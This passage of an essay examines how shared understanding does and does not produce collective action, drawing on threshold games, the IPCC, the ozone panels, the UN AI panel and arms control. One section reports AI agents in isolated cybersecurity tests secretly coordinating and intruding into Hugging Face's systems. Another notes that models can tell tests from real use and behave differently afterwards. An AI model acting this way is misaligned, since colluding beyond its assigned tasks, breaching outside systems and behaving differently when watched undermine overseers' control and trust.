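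Other groups in that study began with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was close to 150. Only 28 per cent of these groups reached 150 when the warning gave a range of 135–165, and 36 per cent when it gave 145–155. After the warning, a group could add at most 100 tokens, so one that had contributed 50 could reach 150 only if every player contributed the maximum in every remaining round. The players faced a small-scale version of the Collingridge dilemma, because they had better information but little time left to use it.

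### Dangers that nobody can put a number on

Some evidence suggests that vagueness does less harm than these games imply. Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, ran a one-off game with 1,500 people chosen to represent the population of Spain. Groups of five had to raise either €5 or €10 to protect their money from a thief. Some participants knew that the two amounts were equally likely, while others did not know the odds. On average, both sets of participants contributed the same amount and expected the same contributions from others. Since nobody knew the threshold for certain, the result shows that not knowing the odds need not make an uncertain threshold worse, but not that uncertain thresholds are harmless.

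People who disliked risk contributed less and expected others to contribute little. Keeping their money seemed prudent when they could not rely on anyone else, but it made the group less safe.

Uncertainty about *when* a disaster will strike has more mixed effects. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, gave 41 groups of six a known target but told some of them that the game might end before its expected tenth round. These players gave earlier and less equally. When the game could end as early as round 6, groups seemed to succeed less often. In those that did succeed, members tended to give more after the rest of the group had given more. The players could not talk, so early payments were their only way to show good intentions.

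*Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) studied a game, *Port of Mars*, in which players are not told what kinds of disaster to expect. Five students run a settlement on Mars. Each chooses between maintaining shared equipment and earning the points needed to win, while unexpected events such as dust storms and crop failures do further damage. Groups that talked more, and whose members cared more about others' rewards, were more likely to survive. What they talked about did not explain the difference. Nobody assigned groups to talk more or less, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can prepare together for dangers they cannot yet describe, and that trust in one another may partly make up for a poor understanding of the threat.

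### From students to states

These experiments show how incentives affect people who understand their situation unusually well. In the threshold games, the experimenters gave everyone in a group the same facts and checked that each player understood the rules. Many groups still failed, even though their members shared a better understanding than real negotiators usually do. This is strong evidence that shared understanding is not *sufficient* for joint action.

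The experiments provide much less evidence about how governments would reach a shared understanding. A government has to decide whether to believe the scientists, and then persuade ministries, companies and voters. It may be far richer or poorer than its neighbours, whereas the students in these threshold games started with equal money. Unlike the students, states can also sign binding treaties, restrict trade or pay a reluctant partner. These powers might help states do better than the students, but quarrels over who should pay might make them do worse. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory ranges do not correspond to any particular range in the climate.

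It is also doubtful that science can supply a narrow enough range. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets may have a threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, or 22 per cent either side of the midpoint. Researchers hope to narrow these ranges by watching for early signs that a system is losing its ability to recover. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, warn that such signs can have other explanations. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that the idea of tipping points is too uncertain and abstract to prompt action or set goals for governance.

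Some system-altering technologies have a simpler threshold. If one release of an engineered pathogen could kill millions, people can tell without a model that even one is too many. It is harder to know whether the danger is real and whether everyone else will hold back. Threshold experiments on climate change do little to answer the first question, because the players never have to decide whether to believe in the catastrophe.

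### When knowledge divides

Better knowledge can also make agreement harder. In the 1980s the political scientist Oran Young argued that negotiators agree more easily when they cannot foresee how a rule will affect their own side. He called this condition a veil of uncertainty, borrowing the idea from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan.

Suppose an agreement would cost two countries 2 units each and prevent a loss of 6 units that would otherwise fall on one of them. If each country thinks it is equally likely to be the victim, each expects to save 3 for a cost of 2, and both sign. If a better forecast identifies the victim before they sign, the other country refuses because it would be paying 2 for nothing. The agreement is still worth making, since it saves 6 for a total cost of 4, but the victim now has to compensate the other country for joining.

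The economists Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph modeled environmental treaties in 2008 and found that the treaties generally achieved less when countries could learn more about the costs and benefits before joining. Surveys of students in the United States and China by Kriss, Loewenstein, Wang and Weber (2011) suggest a psychological reason as well. Each group thought it fair to divide the costs of cutting emissions in a way that suited its own country, and the two groups disagreed less when the survey hid the countries' identities.

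This is consistent with the threshold experiments, where uncertainty about the threshold's location made each contribution less valuable to everybody. Uncertainty about who will suffer instead gives everybody a reason to insure against the harm. Governments might therefore find it easier to agree on rules for solar geoengineering before regional forecasts show whose rainfall it would reduce.

But the veil is a poor basis for a lasting agreement. Forecasts improve and the effects eventually appear, and a country that has done badly then has a reason to leave. Compensation agreed in advance would make that less likely. Concealing the forecasts would be a worse solution, since the people most at risk need them to prepare.

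### Who needs the model

Some writers on collective sense-making cite a mathematical result to argue that a society must have an accurate picture of whatever it tries to control. The result comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

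The title of Conant and Ashby's paper makes a stronger claim than their theorem supports. They consider a system that can be in various states and a regulator that responds to them. The state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator, in their sense, makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure predictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

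If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by dropping one of the responses. In the best possible regulator, all responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so varying them has no benefit. The simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because it assigns one response to each state.

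A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 fits this definition of a model, even though it doesn't represent the house, the weather or the people inside. The definition of "good" is just as undemanding, since a device that always burned the house down would meet it by producing perfectly predictable outcomes.

The theorem also treats the regulator as a single unit and does not specify how its parts must divide the work. In a nuclear power station, designers, operators and inspectors each know how to handle some of the things that can go wrong. Their combined responses may be excellent even if nobody understands the whole plant, and the people living nearby may need to know little more than the evacuation route. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think a whole public must share one model.

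Whose behaviour has to change is a better guide to who needs to share an understanding. The pause in recombinant DNA research depended on a small community of biologists, so an understanding among them was enough to begin it. Slowing the spread of COVID-19 meant changing the daily lives of billions of people, which virologists could not achieve by agreeing among themselves. The public may also matter indirectly, because voters can remove a government whose treaty they consider pointless. These cases support the proportional reading of the claim and extend it beyond the people able to cause harm to those who have to help prevent it.

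### How shared understanding decays

Where many people do have to understand a danger, the channels through which they learn about it can make this harder, as *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2021) argues. People developed their habits of pooling information while living in small groups, but digital networks now connect billions of them, carry claims around the world in minutes and use algorithms to choose what each person sees. Companies built these networks largely to hold people's attention and sell advertising, and neither aim favours accurate information.

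Bak-Coleman and colleagues want the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline" like conservation biology, in which scientists have to give advice before they fully understand the system. Their proposal conflicts with the strict reading of the claim because it assumes people can usefully steer a system they only partly understand.

In a published letter, Cheong and Jones accepted the diagnosis but wanted immediate action. They called for an authentic, local "scale reduction" in social life and for scientists to speak together through every digital channel. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021), in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, doubted both remedies. They asked whether large numbers of people had ever voluntarily reduced the scale of any part of social life, and warned that a hasty restructuring could set off a chain of failures. They also thought scientists had failed to move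 political leaders and the public on COVID-19, despite being unusually united and insistent.

That last judgement is too sweeping, because many governments closed schools and borders within weeks in early 2020. Still, the reply is convincing on the dangers of abrupt change, though less helpful about what to do instead. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom say academics should not engage in large-scale social engineering, and they leave the solution to a wider community of scientists, policymakers, technologists and others. It remains unclear who would act as the steward, and with what authority.

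In a 2020 report for the Alan Turing Institute, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues treat the same problem as one of "epistemic security", which means protecting the processes by which a society produces, spreads and judges reliable information. They distinguish adversaries, who mislead people deliberately, from blunderers, who pass on falsehoods in good faith. Exposing a foreign propaganda campaign does nothing about blunderers. Publishing more facts may not help either, because attention is scarce and people who cannot tell which sources to trust may ignore the reliable ones too.

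The electronic mail game also suggests that a false report can do harm even if no government believes it. If each government suspects that the others might believe it, each becomes less confident that the others will act, and that may be enough to stop it from acting itself.

More recent evidence concerns scientific research, on which everyone else relies. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) cites early studies in which AI increased scientific output but narrowed the range of ideas that scientists explored and put more pressure on peer review. If that continues, governments could have more papers to read and fewer independent checks on them. These studies do not establish that the public understands any particular danger less well than before. The stewardship paper and the epistemic security report do not measure such a decline either, though they offer evidence of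 how shared understanding can decay.

### Agreeing on a mistake

A group may also share a mistaken understanding. The designers of Castle Bravo all made the same wrong assumption about lithium, and closer agreement among them would not have corrected it. Törnberg points out that sustaining cooperation and reaching reliable judgements are separate problems, and that solving one can make the other worse.

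Formal models of scientific communities show how sharing results quickly can lead a whole community to the wrong conclusion. Suppose many researchers are comparing two treatments, and the slightly better one does poorly in its first few trials by chance. If every researcher hears of these results at once, they may all switch to the worse treatment, and nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the results spread slowly, some researchers continue with the better treatment long enough to discover its advantage.

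Törnberg also describes a case in which communication led to coordination that nobody had authorised. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, supposedly in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information about the tests. The agents had developed shared conventions and objectives, but the objectives went beyond their assigned tasks.

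Actors who are about to act together therefore need to hear the same thing at the same time, but those still working out what is true benefit from some independence from one another. Törnberg proposes that when AI systems review research, each assessment be recorded before the reviewers see one another's, and that the reviewers be built on different models where possible, so that they are less likely to share the same errors. Experts assessing a dangerous technology could likewise write down their estimates separately before presenting a combined result to every government at once.

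## How international scientific assessments build a shared picture

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known scientific assessment body, meaning one that reviews existing research for governments but does not regulate. It has presented combined expert judgements to the world's governments since 1990. Its members are 195 governments, but scientists write its reports. Each assessment has three main reports, on the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it, followed by a shorter synthesis.

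### How an IPCC report comes about

Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the outline, schedule and budget. Their involvement makes the report more useful to them because it covers what they want to know, but it also gives them a chance to keep subjects out. According to *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in part because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming.

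Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses among them, seeking a range of scientific views and at least one author from a developing country in each team. The unpaid authors summarise published research, describe disagreements that have serious scientific support, and use standard terms for how certain each finding is. Governments do not take part in the drafting, which is largely why other scientists trust the result.

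Two rounds of review follow. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment on the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check how the authors answered an objection. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors had to address more than 78,000 comments.

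Finally, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line in a meeting where authors check that no change contradicts the chapters. The governments accept the full report as comprehensive and balanced without debating each sentence. According to the IPCC (2024), this endorsement underpins the report's authority. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a sentence in later negotiations once they have approved it.

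The approval process also lets governments weaken or remove material they dislike. In 2014 delegates could not agree on material about how emissions differ between richer and poorer countries, and because time was short they took it out of the summary, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. At the 2023 approval session, which ran two days late, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*. The chapters still contain the detail, but a scholar of the IPCC calls the summary "the only bit most people read" in Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024).

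Relying on published research can make the reports too cautious even when no government interferes. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC found too little research to estimate it. The IPCC was open about the omission, but the range was weakest at covering the kind of sudden change that matters most in the threshold experiments.

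The process has also become slower. The first assessment took 21 months from its opening session to its synthesis, and the sixth took almost seven and a half years, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the next reports. The COVID-19 pandemic and an unusually large number of reports explain some of the difference. Government approval takes little of the time, since the rules allow five to seven working days for approving a synthesis. The two main reviews require about four months in total. Most of the time goes on agreeing a plan, choosing authors, and reading and rewriting, and much of that work makes the reports reliable.

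### Epistemic communities

A body like the IPCC can tell governments what scientists think. In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas used the idea of an epistemic community to explain why governments would listen, and his account became influential. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that field requires. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

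Officials facing a technical problem they do not understand may turn to these experts for advice. Some of the experts become advisers or civil servants, bringing the same understanding into several governments. Haas had earlier used the idea to explain how Mediterranean countries, several of them hostile to one another, came to cooperate against pollution of the sea.

If Haas is right, it may be enough at first for a few hundred well-placed people to share an understanding. But the experts in his cases also share values, so the cases do not show what shared understanding could achieve by itself. It is also hard to tell how much these experts changed policy, since governments may choose advisers who already agree with them. The IPCC is an imperfect example of this kind of expert community because its authors have to reflect a range of views and stay neutral on policy.

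### What the ozone panels did differently

Haas also applied the idea to efforts to protect the ozone layer, in which scientists and officials who knew one another well pressed for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists still disagreed about what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but its members had to review the limits at least every four years, using advice from expert panels. Governments could therefore start with a modest rule and tighten it as they learned more, much as Collingridge recommended.

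One panel assessed the state of the ozone layer and another the effects of its loss. A third group, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, set the ozone system apart by studying how to replace the chemicals. It divided the work by use, such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and fire extinguishers, and many of its experts came from companies that made or used the chemicals. Electronics firms, for example, had been cleaning circuit boards with a CFC. Engineers found that the firms could often use water-based cleaners instead, or a solder that left nothing to clean off.

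In 1989 the technology experts concluded that industry could cut the main CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. The following year governments agreed to phase them out by that date, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the expert panels much of the credit for these stricter limits. Parson argues that companies sent good engineers because taking part helped the companies solve their own problems.

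The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows why cheap substitutes matter so much. Cutting emissions cost each country 4 there. Suppose that engineers find a way to cut for 1.5, while the climate benefits stay the same:

| | B cuts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 3.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 3 |
| **A carries on** | 3, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A now gets 3.5 by cutting and 3 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets 1.5 by cutting and 0 by carrying on. Each country therefore does better by cutting, whatever the other does. Any cost below 2 would have the same effect. A panel that only described the damage more precisely would have left the dilemma in place.

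Other factors besides the panels contributed to this. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined and paid poorer countries to switch. Nothing comparable has been available for fossil fuels, which supply most of the world's energy.

### The UN panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel must report every year, and governments do not approve its reports.

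That independence was contentious. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel is much faster than the IPCC. Its members first met in March 2026 and released their preliminary report less than four months later. In exchange, the panel gave up the IPCC's main political advantage, because no government has endorsed any of its findings.

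Governments also left the panel's working rules open. The IPCC has a plenary of member states to decide its rules, but Oweke describes the resolution that set up the AI panel as vague and says it did not specify how the panel's rules of procedure would be set. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United Kingdom used the appointment vote to urge the panel's members to agree among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

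Rules on conflicts of interest are especially important because four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company. Ukraine raised a similar concern about the expert nominated by Russia, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. Excluding everyone from industry would deprive the panel of knowledge it needs, since companies hold much of it. The ozone panels relied heavily on industry engineers, but some of them worked for firms that bought the chemicals and wanted alternatives. Employees of a few large technology companies are less likely to have such different interests.

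The preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and the reliability of AI systems. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, its main findings include these:

- The capabilities of AI are growing faster than scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, and few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems.
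- More than a billion people use conversational AI each week, but adoption in developing countries lags behind.
- The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.
- Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models.

The panel's "evidence challenge" is the Collingridge dilemma again, and a yearly report partly addresses it. The panel also plans short thematic briefs on fast-moving issues between reports, though Oweke notes that these will undergo less scientific scrutiny. Even a perfect brief would shorten only the time a discovery takes to reach governments, not the years that some harms take to appear.

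### A second assessment of AI

The International AI Safety Report does similar work to the UN panel. It began as an interim report from the UK government, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition under Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers, but the writers had the final say over the content.

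The safety report covers only the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them, whereas the UN panel also covers benefits and matters such as languages and child safety. The two largely agree on risk. The safety report describes an "evidence dilemma" much like the UN panel's evidence challenge. It also says that good evidence is hard to obtain partly because models have increasingly been able to tell a test from real use, so a model may behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

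| Body | Main reports | Governments' role in the text |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Every five to seven years | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Ozone panels | At least every four years | Ask for advice but do not approve the findings |
| UN panel on AI | Every year | None |
| International AI Safety Report | About every year | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |

Agreement between the two AI reports is weaker confirmation than it appears. They have the same chair and draw on much of the same research, so they could easily contain the same mistake.

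### The dispute over the next climate reports

Since January 2024, governments have been unable to agree on when the IPCC should publish the three main reports of its seventh assessment. They settled the timetable for each of the first six assessments within two years of starting. They now disagree about whether all three reports should come out before the next global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement on climate change, concludes in November 2028. The scientists leading the work have proposed finishing all three by September 2028. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several other countries want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to follow in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

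Opponents of a quick process argue that it would exclude scientists from poorer countries, who have fewer resources for publishing research and reviewing drafts. Kari de Pryck, a researcher at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she considered some of the concerns about inclusion legitimate. The group of least developed countries has the most to gain from extra time if resources are the problem, yet it wants the reports before the stocktake. The scientists had already offered longer review periods, but this did not win over the opponents.

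An IPCC meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without a budget or a timetable for the panel's reports. On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027, which lets the work continue, but again put off the timetable until their next in-person meeting (Down To Earth, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026). That meeting should take place in Singapore in March 2027.

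Because the IPCC decides by consensus, a small minority can hold up the rest. The same rule gives its summaries their political weight, so abandoning it would weaken them. The dispute has not stopped the scientific work. After the October meeting, nearly 120 of the 664 authors promised in an open letter to continue, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. They also warned that an assessment cannot serve its purpose if it is published after the decisions it is meant to inform. Governments would then have to rely on the reports of 2021 and 2022 or choose from other sources, which would make it easier for each to pick the science it likes.

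### When a government leaves

Consensus among an assessment body's members means less when an important government is missing. US delegates did not attend the IPCC session in February 2025, and on 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from dozens of international bodies (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). These include the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, according to IISD's *US withdraws from 65 international organizations, UN agencies*. The United States had been the IPCC's biggest funder.

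The United States has taken a similar position on AI. Only it and Paraguay voted against appointing the UN panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The US representative called the panel and the related talks between governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although it had supported the first.

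American scientists can still take part in these assessments, because observer organisations can nominate authors for the IPCC and members of the AI panel do not represent governments. The findings may therefore be just as good without US support. But the US government, which has authority over most of the leading AI companies, has not committed to accepting them. This is a serious gap if the people who most need to share an understanding are those able to use the technology.

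### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Climate scientists can check one another's claims because anyone can study the atmosphere. Exxon's own researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, and the company publicly cast doubt on such forecasts for years. But university scientists reached the same conclusions without needing Exxon's files.

An outsider cannot study an unreleased AI model in this way, because the developer decides who may test it and which results to publish. Oweke points out that industry funds much of AI research, which favours commercial uses over the study of social effects, and that companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable findings by their own staff. A panel that only reviews existing research will have the same gaps. Confidential data from companies would fill some of them, but readers would have to trust the panel's account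 of it. The IPCC lets authors use unpublished material only if they can justify it and reviewers can see it. If the AI panel followed the same rule, it would have to leave out most secret test results.

Most governments cannot assess AI models themselves, so they will have to take an international panel's word. The panel may be their only source of advice that does not come from a company or a rival power. It can tell them that a type of model is dangerous, but it cannot give them the staff to find out whether a new model is of that type or to check that a company has kept a promise. When the UN panel's preliminary report came out, Bengio said that policymakers "must understand these systems" to act effectively, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A yearly report can only begin to provide that understanding.

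### Consensus without enough action

An obvious objection to all these bodies is that shared scientific understanding does not ensure sufficient action. Governments have been approving the IPCC's summaries for more than thirty years, but most have still done too little. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now over 60 per cent higher than in 1990, when the IPCC's first report appeared, and in 2024 the average temperature exceeded pre-industrial levels by more than 1.5 degrees for the first time.

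Defenders can reply that an assessment changes what a government can deny, but not its interests. Guterres made the point about denial at the launch of the AI report, when he said, "We can no longer say we did not know." Matti Goldberg, a former member of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that earlier reports would put more pressure on countries but would not alter the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind climate politics.

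There is good evidence that denial has become harder. IPCC findings helped persuade governments to include the 1.5-degree limit in the Paris Agreement, and international courts have cited them, according to the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science on climate change, noting that the states before it generally agreed on this. Governments also spend days fighting over single words and years over a publication date, which suggests that the reports matter to them. The rise in emissions since 1990 doesn't show that the IPCC failed, because nobody can observe how high emissions would be today without it.

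The reply is still a major concession, because it implies that climate change is largely a prisoner's dilemma, which shared understanding alone cannot solve. Denial also remains possible for a government willing to accept the political consequences, as the US withdrawal shows.

The experience of the ozone panels suggests that an assessment can change what a government sees as its interest if it finds a cheaper way to avoid the harm. The IPCC reports on the costs of cutting emissions, but it surveys whole economies and must stay neutral on policy. The engineers on the ozone panels studied one use of a chemical at a time, alongside the firms that would have to change. A similar group for AI could look for safeguards cheap enough that a company would adopt them even if its rivals did not. The group would have little to recommend at first, because few methods for controlling highly autonomous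 systems exist yet, according to the UN panel, but the ozone engineers also began before they had a substitute for every use.

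## Whether agreement on values is needed

The engineers on the ozone panels could agree on a new way to clean circuit boards without agreeing on much else, but their governments had already decided that the ozone layer was worth protecting. Many people think agreement on what to protect has to come before rules, because rules need a purpose and people who want opposite things from a technology will not write good rules for it.

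Komaitis (2026) takes this view of AI in *The Internet Had a North Star*. He was writing after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, where speakers repeatedly called for safety, accountability and human rights but, in his account, had no common idea of what governing AI should achieve. Governance could serve economic growth, scientific discovery or military advantage, and many developing countries worry most about being shut out of the economic gains. He argues that the internet had a common goal. Its architects believed that any network should be able to connect to any other, regardless of location or owner, and standards and institutions grew up around this principle of interoperability.

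Komaitis's example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Democracies and autocracies have always disagreed about privacy, censorship and surveillance, as he says himself, yet they connected their networks. They shared a technical aim that served each side's own ends. Connecting was also useful in itself, because a network becomes more useful to its users when it joins others. A country that holds back a weapon gets no such benefit if its rival goes ahead. Interoperability also settled only how networks connect. The two sides' values clashed over what people could do with those networks, which it left open.

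Komaitis also blames the United States and China for avoiding joint commitments because each sees AI mainly as a strategic contest. A common purpose might not change this, because two governments can want the same safe outcome while each fears that the other will gain a lead.

### The same rules for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a free society can be stable even though its citizens will never agree about religion and morality. He thought this was possible through an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rules for different moral reasons. Religious toleration is the standard example. A believer may support it because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives.

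Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce. When Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other in the sixteenth century, it was often only because neither could win, and either side would have imposed its faith once it was strong enough. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because each side has its own moral reason to keep the rules. However, Rawls was writing about citizens of a democracy who already regard one another as free and equal, and rival states may not regard each other that way.

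The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people can settle a practical matter without agreeing on the underlying principle. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. In the 1980s, for example, the members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on whether punishment should deter crime or give offenders what they deserved. They started from the sentences that judges had typically been giving, which both sides could accept.

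In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) credit landmarks such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 to agreements that settle what to do without settling why. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. No state voted against the declaration, though eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The declaration was also not legally binding, which made it easier to accept.

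Stix and Maas apply Sunstein's idea to a divide between AI policy researchers who worried mostly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about much more powerful systems in the future. They recommend setting a disagreement aside when it is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Disinformation is one of their examples. Both groups can support the same rule, the first because it wants to protect public debate now, and the second because it thinks a society that cannot tell true from false will handle later dangers badly.

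They also identify three weaknesses. Nobody has worked out where the agreement ends, so it may break down suddenly when the technology changes. A quick deal may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, the parties may agree only on a phrase. For example, a rule that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" requires nothing definite of a company, unlike a rule that AI products must pass named safety tests. Much of the agreement in Geneva, as Komaitis describes it, was on phrases of this kind.

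Their case is also easy, because both groups of researchers wanted responsible AI policy and disagreed mainly about which dangers deserved attention. It provides little evidence about conflicts between a regulator and a company that profits from the danger, or between two hostile states.

### Bargains between self-interested states

The political scientist Robert Keohane's account of cooperation does apply to rivals. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state's pursuit of its own interests happens to help the others, so nobody has to adjust. Cooperation means changing one's policy to suit others, usually through bargaining, and it is needed only where interests conflict. Even friendly countries that would all gain from freer trade disagree about it and have to negotiate, because imports hurt particular industries and governments try to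 shield them.

States with partly common interests may still fail to reach a deal if bargaining is too slow or they know too little about one another. Keohane's *The demand for international regimes* (1982) argues that states create international regimes, meaning lasting sets of rules and procedures for one area of policy, partly because these provide information and make agreements easier to reach. Twenty countries negotiating in pairs would need 190 separate negotiations. A standing forum lets them use one set of rules, trade a concession on one subject for one on another, and see who has kept earlier promises.

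The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 countries signed in 1947, worked much like this. Cuba and Czechoslovakia, both founding members, stayed in after communists took power. But the United States stopped applying the agreement to Czechoslovakia in 1951, so a common forum did not guarantee cooperation between ideological enemies.

Realists, who think states care above all about power and security, object that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its rival benefits more. Suppose a deal gives country A 6 units of benefit and country B 2. If B counts each unit of A's lead as half a unit of harm, the deal is worth 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 to B, so B has no reason to sign. Keohane acknowledges that governments sometimes think this way. This is especially likely with a technology that has military uses, because the size of the lead may decide who wins a war.

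He also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. The main economic regimes were formed after the Second World War under the leadership of the United States, which was then powerful enough to bear much of the cost. His theory therefore gives more reason for optimism about a technology that existing institutions can govern than about one that needs a new regime when no state is dominant.

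### Arms control between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union are the hardest test, since each regarded the other's political system as illegitimate and expected it to fail. Their one large common interest, avoiding nuclear war, was not enough to produce quick results. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the two governments could not agree on it.

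Scientists from both countries began meeting regularly in 1957, when 22 researchers from ten countries gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences had no official standing, so participants could discuss ideas that diplomats could not yet propose. Several participants also advised their governments.

The first important agreement was about testing. Fallout from the Castle Bravo explosion of 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and set off protests in many countries. Formal talks on a test ban began in 1958 but stalled over underground explosions, which were hard to tell from small earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Scientists at a Pugwash meeting in 1962 suggested sealed automatic earthquake detectors as a partial substitute, but the two governments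 still did not agree.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In August 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. All three could accept this ban while still disagreeing about inspections. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before.

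The 1972 agreements depended on a less obvious idea, that missile defences could make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 600 of the victim's. The remaining 400 are enough to ruin the attacker, so neither side attacks. Now suppose one side also has 400 interceptors that never miss. They would be of limited use against all 1,000 missiles but would stop the 400 left after a surprise attack. That side might believe it could safely strike first, and the other side would have reason to build more missiles or strike first itself.

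When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected it and insisted that defence was moral. Five years later, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country to 200 interceptors. Against that many interceptors, half of the victim's surviving missiles in the example above would get through. A separate interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads, and both sides kept fitting several to each missile.

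### Whether ideas or interests did the work

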